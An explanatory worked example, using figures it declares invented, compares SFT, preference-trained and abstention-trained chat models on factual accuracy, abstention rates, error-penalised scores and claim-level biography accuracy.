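Suppose a developer has three versions of a chat model with 3 billion parameters. One has had ordinary SFT, one has also had preference training, and one has had SFT with "I don't know" as the reply to unfamiliar questions. The developer asks each version 1,000 short factual questions without search, and has a model judge compare its replies to 500 open-ended prompts with those of the ordinary SFT version. All the figures are invented:

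| Version | Win rate (%) | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 50 | 31 | 63 | 6 | −32 | −158 |
| With preference training | 62 | 27 | 70 | 3 | −43 | −183 |
| With abstention examples | 41 | 25 | 20 | 55 | 5 | −35 |

Scores are points per 100 questions. The judge prefers the version with preference training, which is the least accurate when it does answer. Ordinary SFT has the highest accuracy, and the abstaining version has the highest score once the penalty for errors is substantial.

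The developer can work out how large the penalty must be for the abstaining version to be the better choice. With a penalty of L, ordinary SFT scores 31 − 63L and the abstaining version scores 25 − 20L, which are equal when L is 6/43, or about 0.14. So the abstaining version is better for factual questions unless a wrong answer does less than about a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good. But at a penalty of 3 the abstaining version scores −35, so it should not answer such questions from memory, and the developer would do better to connect it to a search tool.

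Before concluding that the abstaining version has less knowledge, the developer should tell it that errors carry no penalty and ask the questions again. If it now answers 30% correctly, it has nearly as much knowledge as the version trained with ordinary SFT and was only guessing less often.

The developer then checks some biographies claim by claim. On average, the version with preference training makes 14 claims, of which 8 are true, and the abstaining version makes 6, of which 5 are true. The abstaining version scores higher on FActScore's measure, 83% to 57%. If a reader wants about ten true claims, the version with preference training scores higher on the measure that penalises omissions, 67% to 63%. For a company printing the biographies on museum labels, the six false claims from the version with preference training probably matter more than the three true ones missing from the abstaining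 version.
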